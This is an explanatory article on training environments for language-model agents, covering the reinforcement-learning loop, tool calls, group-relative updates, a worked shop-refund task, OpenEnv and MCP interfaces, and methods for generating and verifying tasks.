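# Training environments for language-model agents: how they set tasks, run tool calls and judge results

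## Background: reinforcement learning and agents that use tools

A training environment for a language-model agent is software in which a language model practises multi-step tasks. The environment sets a task, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and scores the outcome. Developers then use the records of these attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing environments into eight domains, including coding, graphical interfaces, games and tool use, and describes them as serving both to train and to test models. The loop of action and feedback in these environments comes from reinforcement learning, which researchers applied to games and simulated robots long before they applied it to language models.

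### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make sequences of decisions. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible next action, based on what the agent has seen so far. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. One complete run is called an attempt (also an episode or rollout), and the record of its actions, observations and rewards is called a trajectory.

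In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on it and six other games. The environment's state is the full internal state of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The network received only the screen image, not this state, and its reward was the change in score. *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analysing trained agents, uses a typical version of this set-up: four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left), five lives, a positive reward for destroying bricks, and an observation of four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback on an action may arrive thousands of time-steps later. Their method still beat earlier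 ones on six of the seven games and a human expert on three, using the same architecture and settings for all seven.

Connecting a game to a learning algorithm takes some code, and Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, reduced that code to a common form with two main functions. The first, `reset`, puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation. The second, `step`, takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for whether the attempt is over, and a slot for extra information. A whole attempt then fits in a few lines:

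```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

Brockman and colleagues specified the environment but not the agent, so that researchers could use any learning method. They also gave every environment a version number that goes up with each change, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

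Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, separates two reasons for an attempt to end, a change that matters well beyond games (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). Termination means the attempt has reached a state that ends it, such as success or failure. Truncation means time has run out, though the agent could have gone on. In the paper's example of a car race, if the last lap terminates the attempt, a car that would crash just past the finish line loses nothing by it. If the attempt is truncated instead, the algorithm must count the reward the car could still have earned, so it favours safer driving at the end.

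The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. It describes a world that changes step by step, partly by chance, while the decision-maker sees only some signs of its condition. "Markov" means that the present state and the chosen action fix the odds of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing to them. "Partially observable" means that the agent does not see that state directly. Towers and colleagues write the process as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ):

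| Symbol | Meaning | In Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every internal condition of the emulator |
| A | the possible actions | do nothing, fire, right, left |
| T(s, a) | the probabilities of the next state, given state s and action a | how the emulator moves the ball and paddle |
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward for going from s to s′ by action a | the change in the score |
| Ω | the possible observations | every picture the screen can show |
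| O(s) | the probabilities of the observations in state s | how the emulator draws the screen |
| μ | the probabilities of the starting states | how a new game begins |

In these terms, `reset` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s), while `step` draws s′ from T(s, a) and returns an observation from O(s′) together with the reward. The agent cannot see s, so its policy has to work from the history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Li and colleagues write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action a at step t given the history. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For tasks with a definite end, γ may also equal 1.

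### Language models that call tools

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the computer stores as integers. It produces one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. This makes it a policy in the sense above, with the text so far as its input and the next token as its action. The context window limits the amount of text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines it as the maximum number of tokens in one call to the model, including both input and output.

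By itself, a model only produces text. To let it do more, a developer lists tools in its prompt. These are functions such as a web search, a database query or a shell command, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in the arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; other software executes the request and returns the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model writes a call to `get_weather` with the arguments `{"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "celsius"}`. The application runs the function and sends back `15 degrees`, which the model uses in its reply to the user.

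The software around the model, called the harness, builds the prompt, passes on the model's tool calls, adds each result to the text and queries the model again, until the model writes a message with no tool call. In Codex, the OpenAI coding agent that Bolin describes, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing. An agent may make hundreds of calls before it answers, which can fill the context window, so Codex replaces the text with a shorter version when it passes a set length. The history h of a language-model agent is therefore the text in the context window, and how much of the past it holds depends on both the harness and the model.

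The terms "agent" and "policy" do not yet have settled meanings. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports the popular formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, and counts prompts and tools as part of what shapes the policy. Li and colleagues use "policy" to mean the model's parameters alone. This narrower usage is more convenient for discussing training, because the update changes the model's weights but not the harness. The wider usage is helpful in testing, since a score for "an agent" measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* observes.

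Researchers applied reinforcement learning to language models before those models used tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this earlier form as a "degenerate" decision process with a single step. The model receives one prompt and writes one response, a preference model or a rule scores the response, and the attempt ends. Tool calls make this a full decision process with multiple steps, since a call can change the state of something outside the text, and what the agent can usefully do next depends on what its last call did.

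### Learning from recordings or from attempts

One of the two main ways to train such an agent is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce recorded trajectories token by token. The trajectories come from people, a stronger model or a program. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), for example, uses 30,395 recorded demonstrations, each containing the user's task, the tool descriptions, the calls, their results and the final response. The model is trained to predict only the tokens on its own side. Tool results serve only as context, which makes sense, since the model should read them rather than make them up.

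Recordings give the model guidance at every token, but according to *PACT* (2026), the model learns to follow fixed traces rather than to improve the results of its own attempts. When several routes lead to the goal, the training favours whichever one the demonstrator happened to take. A competent demonstrator also seldom makes the mistakes a weaker model would, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them.

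In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. Training alternates between collecting a batch of scored attempts and updating the model's weights. This requires a working environment and reliable scores, but no demonstrations.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the same update. For each token in the training text, both methods calculate the weight change that would make the token more probable, then multiply that change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model has just produced the text and the coefficient depends on the reward. A negative coefficient makes the token less probable.

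Both differences seem to matter. In experiments with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model with fine-tuning on those from the current model. The two methods performed about equally early on, but the second later did clearly better. A method that also made wrong answers less likely did better still. For tool use, Wolfe's *Agentic RL* reviews ToRL, whose developers gave mathematics models a code interpreter and trained them by reinforcement learning alone. A model with 7 billion parameters finished 14.7 percentage points above a baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the share of problems on which the model wrote code rose from 40% to 80% within 100 training steps.

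It is less clear how much of such a gain is new ability. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* was right more often when its answer was chosen by a vote among several samples, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not rise. The paper interprets this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The result comes from one model on mathematics questions, so it does not settle the matter for long tasks with tools.

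Reinforcement learning struggles when a model almost never succeeds, because there is almost nothing to reinforce. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that training can stagnate when the model's own samples are poor, and lists attempted fixes that mix in expert trajectories or alternate supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Most of that work concerns single-turn reasoning such as mathematics, so there is less evidence for tool use. A simpler and common approach is to fine-tune on recorded examples before starting reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeekMath* did.

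### The group-relative update

Reinforcement learning needs to compare each score with the score expected on that task, because a score of 1 means little if the model always passes. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network's prediction with the average score from a group of attempts at the same task. Wolfe calls GRPO the most common choice for training agents, although GLM-5.2's developers moved to PPO for long tasks.

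The coefficient for attempt i, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and only the first succeeds, so that the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, which puts the first attempt 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The first attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the other three has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some software divides by 3 instead of 4 inside the root. The advantages are then 1.5 and −0.5, in the same proportion.)

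The update raises the probability of the successful attempt and lowers the probability of each failed one a third as strongly. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so an unnecessary step in the successful attempt gets the same 1.73 as the step that solved the task. The four advantages add up to zero, so if all four attempts are equally long and open with the same tool call, their effects on that call cancel out, and the model learns from the parts where the attempts differ. If all four had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

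To keep the change to the model small, GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion from its value when the model made the attempts. It also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When nearly all attempts in a group succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so the advantages grow. If scores are 0 or 1 and a share p of attempts succeed, a successful attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p), which is 1 when half the group succeeds and 1.73 when a quarter does. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone success would have an advantage of about 7.9, even if the scoring program had marked it as a success by mistake.

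## What an environment for a language-model agent is, and how it differs from a classical one

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, call the cycle of task, action and score the generation-execution-feedback loop and write it as:

L = (T_gen, Exec, Eval) : I → T × (O × A)* × ℝᵏ

The names in brackets are the three stages, and the part after the colon gives the loop's input and output. The input is a user's intention, from the set I of things a user might want. The output is a task from the set T, a sequence of observations and actions (the star allows any length), and k feedback scores. In the group-relative update each attempt has a single score, so k is 1. A larger k allows separate scores, for example for correctness and efficiency. The scores may apply to single steps, to the whole trajectory or to both.

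The formula omits the weight update and the agent, even though the actions depend on the agent. In the full cycle that Huang and colleagues describe, the environment scores the agent's attempts and keeps the useful ones. Training on those attempts updates the agent's weights, and the updated agent starts the next round.

### A shop with two mugs

Suppose that a simulated shop keeps its records in five database tables. At the start of a task they contain these rows, along with rows for other customers:

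| Table | Rows that matter here |
|---|---|
| `customers` | C7, Dana Reed, dana@example.com |
| `orders` | 1042, customer C7, delivered, paid by credit card |
| `order_items` | 1042-1, red mug, $12, delivered; 1042-2, blue mug, $14, delivered |
| `returns` | none |
| `refunds` | none |

The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Result | Change to the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders` | email | the customer's order numbers | none |
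| `get_order` | order number | items, prices, status, payment method | none |
| `create_return` | order number, list of items | a return number | a new row in `returns`; the items' status becomes "return requested" |
| `issue_refund` | return number, method (`original` or `gift_card`) | the amount refunded | a new row in `refunds` |

The instruction reads: "Please return the red mug from my order and refund me to a gift card. I'm keeping the blue one. My email is dana@example.com."

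The generation stage must produce this instruction, the starting rows and a verifier, which here is a program that checks the tables at the end. In the execution stage, a competent agent looks up Dana's orders, opens order 1042, finds that the red mug is item 1042-1, registers a return for that item alone and refunds $12 to a gift card. In the feedback stage, the verifier gives a score of 1 if the tables contain that return and that refund and the blue mug's row is unchanged, and 0 otherwise. An agent that returned both mugs would get 0 even if its message to Dana was helpful.

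### The parts and their names

Most of the shop's parts are components of a partially observable Markov decision process. The tables are the state, the agent's calls and messages are the actions, the code behind the tools is the transition function, and the tool results are the observations. The verifier computes the reward. A working environment also needs a limit on calls or time, and something to run on, which NVIDIA's documentation for its environment library NeMo Gym calls a runtime. The runtime may be an ordinary process on the developer's computer or a container, which packages a program with its own file system. A runtime that isolates what the agent does from everything else is a sandbox.

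A task is narrower than an environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision process into these two parts. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, ⟨S, A, P⟩, which determine what can happen. The task consists of the reward function, which defines what the agent should achieve, together with the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the horizon, ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩. If Dana wanted to return the blue mug instead, the agent would have a new task in the same environment, whereas adding a fifth tool to the shop would create a different environment.

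Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, make almost the same distinction. They define an environment as a set of actions plus the context that determines their effects, and a task as a prompt plus a grader. In *ClawLoop*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead put everything into the task: the instruction, the starting files, the available actions, the transition function and the verifier. This is a natural choice when each task comes with its own files and installed programs.

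A dataset can store the shop's tasks, one per line, each with an instruction, starting rows and an expected result, but it cannot return a result for a tool call. Li and colleagues describe training on fixed data as an open loop, because the model's output does not affect what it reads next. In the shop, an agent that opens the wrong order sees the wrong items and can try again.

The harness connects the model to the shop, and developers have to decide which code belongs in the harness and which in the shop. Prime Intellect's *BYO Harness*, part of the documentation for a widely used environment library, sets a strict rule that any tool that defines the task's actions, observations, success condition or domain state belongs with the tasks. By that rule, `create_return` belongs in the shop, while the code that shortens an overlong context belongs in the harness. A benchmark is a fixed set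 of tasks with a protocol for comparing agents on them. According to NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, it can use the same kind of environment as training, with different tasks and precautions against contamination.

Developers do not use these words consistently, least of all "harness". NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* page defines an environment as a dataset, an agent harness, a verifier and state, and Hanchung Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, also includes the harness. Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes an environment as a set of tasks combined with a harness, but another page of its documentation treats the harness as part of the agent. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of game-like tasks for language models, the policy consists of the model's parameters and the harness. Yang and colleagues use "harness" for the sandbox itself.

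For training, the most practical definition of the environment is the broadest one, which covers everything outside the model that determines what it can do, what its actions change, what it sees and how it is scored. Training changes only the model's weights, so the model adapts to everything else. The environment therefore includes the harness, which still needs its own name because developers often replace it while keeping the same tools and tasks.

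Barber and Denain note that some people also use "an environment" to mean one container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A clone of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, but one task per environment is more common in coding because another code repository is easy to set up. Counts of environments are therefore hard to compare. A table in Huang and colleagues lists 592 environments and 11,840 tasks, or 20 tasks per environment, for AgentGen, a system that generates planning problems. For SWE-smith, which generates coding problems, the table lists 50,137 tasks but no number of environments.

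### The shop compared with Breakout

| | Breakout | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | four commands | any text, including tool calls with arguments |
| Hidden state | the emulator's memory, though the screen shows most of what matters | the database, apart from the rows the agent looks up |
| Source of tasks | the game | people or programs that write requests |
| Source of reward | the game's own score | a verifier for each task |
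| Knowledge at the start | none | language, and much about shops, orders and refunds |
| One step | the emulator advances a few frames | the model writes a call, then a tool runs |
| Reset | restart the game | restore the tables, and whatever else the calls changed |
| Side effects | none outside the emulator | none in a simulation, but real ones if the tools are live |

A language-model agent has a far larger action space than a classical agent. A short tool call is about 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, texts of that length. An agent that chose its tokens at random would practically never issue a refund. A language model can learn in the shop because its earlier training already makes sensible calls likely. The Breakout network started from random weights and had to discover what the paddle does, which was feasible with only four commands. Luo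 and colleagues, who analysed about 2,000 publications, conclude that research on environments has split into two branches, one that builds on what language models already know and one that studies generalization within a specific domain.

Still, some environments for language models have small action spaces. Li and colleagues classify WebShop, a simulated shopping site in which agents search and click buttons, as having a finite set of actions. *GlyphBench* has more than 360 tasks, each with its own short list of named actions.

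Hidden state matters more in the shop than in Breakout, because the agent has to work out what to look up. The data company Turing tested this in Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings. Agents succeeded in roughly 90% of tasks that gave the calendars' exact identifiers, but in only about 40% of the same tasks when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). Dana's request is the harder kind, because it refers to "my order" and not order 1042. Realistic systems also hide much more than five tables. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company, has 164 tables and 512 tools, according to Lee.

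Breakout came with a task and a score because its makers had designed it for human players. Someone has to create both for the shop, and companies now sell this work. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, one of these companies, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A faulty task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to write.

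Each step can also take a lot of computation, because the model has to write the call, often after some reasoning, and a call to a live service may carry a fee. Huang and colleagues identify the cost of such calls as a bottleneck, and describe how developers avoid it by putting a stored copy of a database behind the tools. A copy also makes it easy to start again. An agent that can run programs may leave behind files or running processes that restoring the database would not remove, so developers often give each attempt a fresh container. With live tools a reset may be impossible, since a sent email, for example, cannot be taken back. Some designers also choose not to reset everything. Lee reports that in EnterpriseOps-Gym, what an agent does in one task affects the state it finds in the next.

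Li and colleagues say that traditional simulators have predefined states and actions and fixed transitions, while environments for language-model agents are more open-ended. This is only partly true of the shop, because its tables, tools and rules are as fixed as those of a game, though the agent's text and the customer's requests can vary widely.

### Generated levels and automatic curricula

Programs generated tasks for learning agents well before language models used tools. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that build each level from a random seed, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. Agents needed hundreds or thousands of training levels before they could handle new ones, so memorizing a few layouts was a real risk.

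Other systems also chose the difficulty automatically. POET, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), repeatedly altered obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tried walkers from one course on others. PAIRED, by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), trained one network to design mazes for two others to solve. The designer's reward was the gap between the two solvers' scores, so the designer gained nothing from an impossible maze, where both solvers scored zero, or from an easy one, where both did well.

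Setting several tasks in one environment is not new either. Luo and colleagues give the example of a maze where the task can be to find the exit, patrol the corridors or avoid traps.

In this older work, however, every generated level usually had the same definition of success. All levels of a Procgen game share a scoring rule, every POET course rewards walking forward, and every PAIRED maze has a goal to reach, so a new level didn't need a new reward. In the shop, the requests "Return the red mug" and "cancel my order if it hasn't shipped, otherwise return both mugs" need different checks for success, so the generator has to produce an instruction, a starting state and a verifier that are consistent with one another. If they aren't, training rewards the wrong behaviour. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by having a model write a program that creates the starting files and computes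 the correct answer from them.

Newer generators also vary more of the environment. Procgen's designers wrote the rules of each game by hand and used a program to generate the layout. Li and colleagues describe Agent World Model, which generates whole environments, including the program code and the database behind the tools. In Luo and colleagues' notation, the generator now produces S, A and P as well as the starting states and the reward.

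### Cases at the border

A mathematics question with no tools is an environment by some definitions and not by others. Prime Intellect uses "What is 2+2?", with a function that checks the answer, as an example of the simplest environment. Barber and Denain write that most mathematics problems do not need an environment, because the model does not have to use tools. Such a question fits the three-stage loop, with one action in the execution stage. But nothing the model writes changes what it sees next, so for training the question works like a dataset with a scoring function. If the model gets a Python interpreter, it can test an idea, read the result and change its approach, so the question becomes a task with several steps.

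The live web has states, actions and observations, but nobody can reset it. Li and colleagues classify it as nondeterministic, since pages change and pop-ups appear in ways no one can fully model. This makes comparisons between attempts less reliable, and the group-relative update depends on those comparisons. If a shop's website sells out of an item between the second and third attempts, the difference in their scores partly reflects the stock rather than the agent's choices. According to *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex team, 2026), a report on a model for long professional tasks, an exact replay has to preserve the outside conditions, tool versions and random seeds. Developers who need exact replay can train agents on saved copies of websites. The agent still learns about the web, but its environment is the copy, together with the tasks, limits and scoring that the developers add.

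In a more realistic version of the shop, a second language model would play Dana and answer the agent's questions. Huang and colleagues count users as part of the environment, so her replies would be observations like any tool result. *Apodex 1.1* distinguishes user messages from tool results because a user can change the goal and a tool result cannot, though it may show that the goal is out of reach. In its scheme, a message that only clarifies the request belongs to the same task, but one that changes the requested outcome starts a new task, even if the work so far carries over. If Dana decided halfway through to return the blue mug as well, an agent that did as she asked would fail the original verifier, which requires the blue mug's row to stay unchanged.

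Huang and colleagues note that when several agents work together or compete, the behaviour of each becomes part of the environment for the others. The boundary of the environment therefore depends on which model the developer is training. If the shop's agent is in training and asks a warehouse agent whether the mug has arrived, the reply is an observation. *Apodex 1.1* likewise treats reports from subordinate agents as tool responses. Treating the warehouse agent as part of the environment works as long as that agent stays the same. If it is learning too, the probable results of each action change during training, and behaviour that earned a high score early on may stop working.

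### OpenEnv and the Model Context Protocol

OpenEnv, an open-source library, applies the Gym interface to environments for language-model agents. Its *Getting Started* page lists Atari games, chess and simulated robots alongside a calendar, a financial question-answering task and several coding environments. A training program controls all of them with Gym's `reset` and `step` functions, plus a third, `state`, which returns information about the current attempt. The environment computes the reward itself, according to OpenEnv's *Concepts*.

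When an environment stores a list of tasks, `reset` can also select one of them. In an example from OpenEnv's *The Task API*, an environment has 7,595 test problems, and `env.reset(split="test", index=12)` starts an attempt at one of them. Most of what Huang and colleagues call generation is then finished long before training, and only the choice of a task remains. Games and other environments that create each attempt from scratch do not need such a list.

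The tools need a description that the model can read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for this. A program that wants to use tools sends the request `tools/list` to find out which ones exist, and `tools/call` to run one. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a tool's definition includes a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. For the shop's refund tool, it could look like this:

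```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund the items of a registered return.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "return_id": {"type": "string"},
      "method": {"type": "string", "enum": ["original", "gift_card"]}
    },
    "required": ["return_id", "method"]
  }
}
```

OpenEnv combines the two interfaces by treating each tool call as an action. The loop for the shop then closely resembles the one for Breakout:

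```
obs = env.reset(split="train", index=12)
for turn in range(max_turns):
    call = model.decide(obs)
    obs = env.step(CallToolAction(tool_name=call.name,
                                  arguments=call.arguments))
    if obs.done:
        break
```

The training program uses `reset`, `step` and `state`, while the agent sees only the tools. OpenEnv reserves the names `reset`, `step`, `state` and `close` so that no tool can have them. An agent that could call `reset` might erase a wrong refund and try again, and one that could read the full state would not need to look anything up. Because every tool call passes through `step`, the training program can count the calls, assign rewards and end the attempt.

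Agents can also use the same tools without a training program. In the mode that OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* recommends for live services, agents call the tools directly, and nothing counts their steps or scores them. A developer could train an agent on the simulated shop and then offer the same four tools to other agents as a service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not keep track of separate attempts. Its July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls now returns an identifier, which the caller passes back as an ordinary argument. In training, many copies of Dana's task may run at once, and a refund in one must not appear in another. OpenEnv handles this outside MCP by giving each connection from the training program its own instance of the environment.

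Some environments depart from this pattern. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation noted that OpenEnv's financial environment used MCP while its version of the word game Wordle still had its own type of action. Some environments also do without the `step` function. Coding agents such as Codex come with a harness that runs its own loop instead of waiting for a training program to request each action. For such cases NVIDIA's *Resources Server APIs* include a protocol with two main calls, `seed_session` to prepare the starting state and `verify` to score the attempt. Between those calls, the harness decides when to query the model and when to stop.

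## What a task consists of, and how tasks are generated

One way to check that a generated task's instruction, starting state and verifier are consistent is to write a program that solves the task, run it, and see whether the verifier accepts the result. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, make this program part of the task itself:

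T = (x, v, Db⁰, π*)

Here x is the instruction, v is the verifier, Db⁰ is the starting database and π* is the reference solution, a program that completes the task with the same tools the agent has. The agent receives the instruction and has to get any other information it needs by calling tools.

Szot and colleagues at Apple built a system called SynthAPI around this definition. They used it to generate 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated applications so they could measure how the mix of training data affects the resulting agents. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote both the applications and the tasks.

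### Building the mug task

SynthAPI creates an application first and then writes tasks for it. If it were building the shop, the steps would look like this:

| Step | The model receives | The model writes | In the mug task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application description | a category, such as shopping | a name, a summary and a list of things users can do | "return an item", "choose a refund method" |
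| Schema | the description | definitions of the data types | the columns of the five tables |
| API code | the description and schema | the tools, as Python functions | `find_orders`, `get_order`, `create_return`, `issue_refund` |
| Instruction | a sample of the things users can do, and earlier instructions | a short request | Dana's request |
| Verifier | the instruction, schema and API code | a function that returns true or false | a check for one return, one refund and an unchanged blue mug |
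| Core data | the instruction, verifier and schema | the rows that make the task possible | Dana, order 1042 and its two mugs |
| Distractor data | the schema, tools and earlier data | realistic but irrelevant rows | Dana's older orders, other customers |
| Reference solution | the instruction, verifier and full database | a program that calls the tools | a return for item 1042-1 and a gift-card refund |

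The shop is far smaller than the median SynthAPI application, which has 144 tools, 55 data types and 81 actions a user can take. The model usually receives two of these actions when it writes an instruction. Its prompt asks for one or two sentences of roughly 15 to 40 words, with the difficulty coming from a single constraint or decision rather than a long list of steps. In Dana's request, the constraint is that the blue mug stays, although it belongs to the same order as the red one.

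The model writes the verifier before any data exist. The verifier therefore cannot mention order 1042, and has to identify the mugs by their names and Dana's email address:

```
def verify(start, end):
    red = item(end, "dana@example.com", "red mug")
    returns = added(start, end, "returns")
    refunds = added(start, end, "refunds")
    return (
        len(returns) == 1 and returns[0].items == [red.id]
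        and len(refunds) == 1
        and refunds[0].return_id == returns[0].id
        and refunds[0].method == "gift_card"
        and item(end, "dana@example.com", "blue mug")
            == item(start, "dana@example.com", "blue mug")
    )
```

In this sketch, `item` looks up something Dana ordered, and `added` lists the rows that are new since the start.

The core data must then fit both the instruction and the verifier. The median size of the core data is 59 rows, and the model adds batches of distractors to them. The distractors make the agent search and choose, but they must not satisfy the verifier at the start or stop the reference solution from working. SynthAPI can also create several tasks from one instruction by writing several databases for it.

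The reference solution comes last:

```
def solve():
    return_id = create_return(order_id="1042", items=["1042-1"])
    issue_refund(return_id=return_id, method="gift_card")
```

This program makes two calls, but an agent needs at least four. The model had the whole database in its prompt when it wrote the program, so it could specify item 1042-1 without looking it up.

### The feasibility filter

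SynthAPI keeps a task only if it meets two conditions:

v(Db⁰) = 0

v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1

The first condition requires the verifier to reject the untouched starting state. The mug task meets it because the tables initially contain no new return. The second requires the verifier to accept the database left by the reference solution, which for this task contains a return for item 1042-1 and a $12 refund to a gift card.

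Requiring the verifier to reject the starting state rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, such as those whose verifier always returns true. Requiring it to accept the solved state rules out many tasks with missing data, broken tools or impossible requirements. For example, if the core data described the mug as "crimson", the verifier's search for a "red mug" would find nothing, and SynthAPI would discard the task.

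The filter tests only two of the many states an agent might produce. A verifier that checked only for a new refund to a gift card would reject the starting state and accept the solved one, so the task would pass the filter. But that verifier would also accept an agent that returned both mugs. The filter can also miss errors because the same model writes the verifier and the solution. If the model overlooks the sentence about the blue mug both times, the solution passes the verifier and the filter keeps the task.

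A stricter filter also tests whether the verifier rejects a nearly correct solution. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, generate command-line tasks in which each part has a key step, where the usual approach goes wrong in that particular software. They instruct the model to write checks that fail if the solution runs without this step. When they removed the key steps from finished solutions, the checks failed in 598 of 604 cases. For the mug task, a developer could run a solution that returns both mugs and require the verifier to reject the result.

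### Starting from the tools

Some generators have a model write the instruction first, and the sequence of tool calls then depends on what the instruction requires. Others choose the sequence first and then write an instruction to match. To do so, they need a tool graph, which has an arrow from one tool to another if the second can follow from the first.

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for 842 tools in 85 environments. They used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. If one tool's output was similar enough to another tool's input, they drew an arrow between the two. A language model then removed false links and added missing ones. Without that correction, tools with no inputs or outputs, such as `delete_all_notes`, would have stayed unconnected.

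A random walk along the arrows may reach a tool before all its inputs are available. EnvFactory avoids this by separating external inputs, which a user could provide, from internal ones, which have to come from another tool. When it selects a tool, it works backwards until it has a source for every internal input. In the shop, `issue_refund` needs a refund method, which Dana can provide, and a return number, which has to come from `create_return`. EnvFactory therefore adds `create_return`, which needs item numbers from `get_order`. That tool needs an order number from `find_orders`, which needs only an email address. Dana can provide that, so the chain is complete.

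A model then invents a user, a starting database and a request that fits the chain. Such requests tend to read like lists of instructions, so EnvFactory replaces identifiers with descriptions, leaves out steps that the agent can infer and adds some ambiguity. Agents then attempt the rewritten request in a sandbox, and the best attempt becomes the reference. In a small test comparing 250 trajectories with rewritten requests and 250 with the originals, rewriting raised scores by 0.4 to 1 percentage point on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use. Training on 2,575 tasks made with the whole method raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 33.5% to 48.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

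EnvFactory's links are plausible, but nobody has necessarily seen them work. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, instead took links from records of agents using tools, many of them on real services. They collected more than 200,000 trajectories and used fixed rules to find three kinds of dependency between adjacent calls:

- In a data dependency, the later call uses a value that the earlier one returned, as when `issue_refund` uses the return number from `create_return`.
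- In a state dependency, the earlier call changes an object that the later one reads or changes. After `create_return`, for example, `get_order` shows a new status for the mug.
- In a retry dependency, a call fails and the agent succeeds with a different tool, as when `create_return` rejects an item number and the agent goes back to `get_order`.

Data dependencies make up 69% of the links, state dependencies 25% and retries 6%. The weight of a link from call i to call j is

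w(i, j) = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

where Nᵢ counts how often i occurs in the records and Nᵢⱼ how often j comes directly after it. If an agent looked up an order 200 times and registered a return immediately afterwards 50 times, that link would have a weight of 0.25. ToolSpace drops rare links. It also drops supposed data links in which two calls merely share a common value, such as a limit of 10 results.

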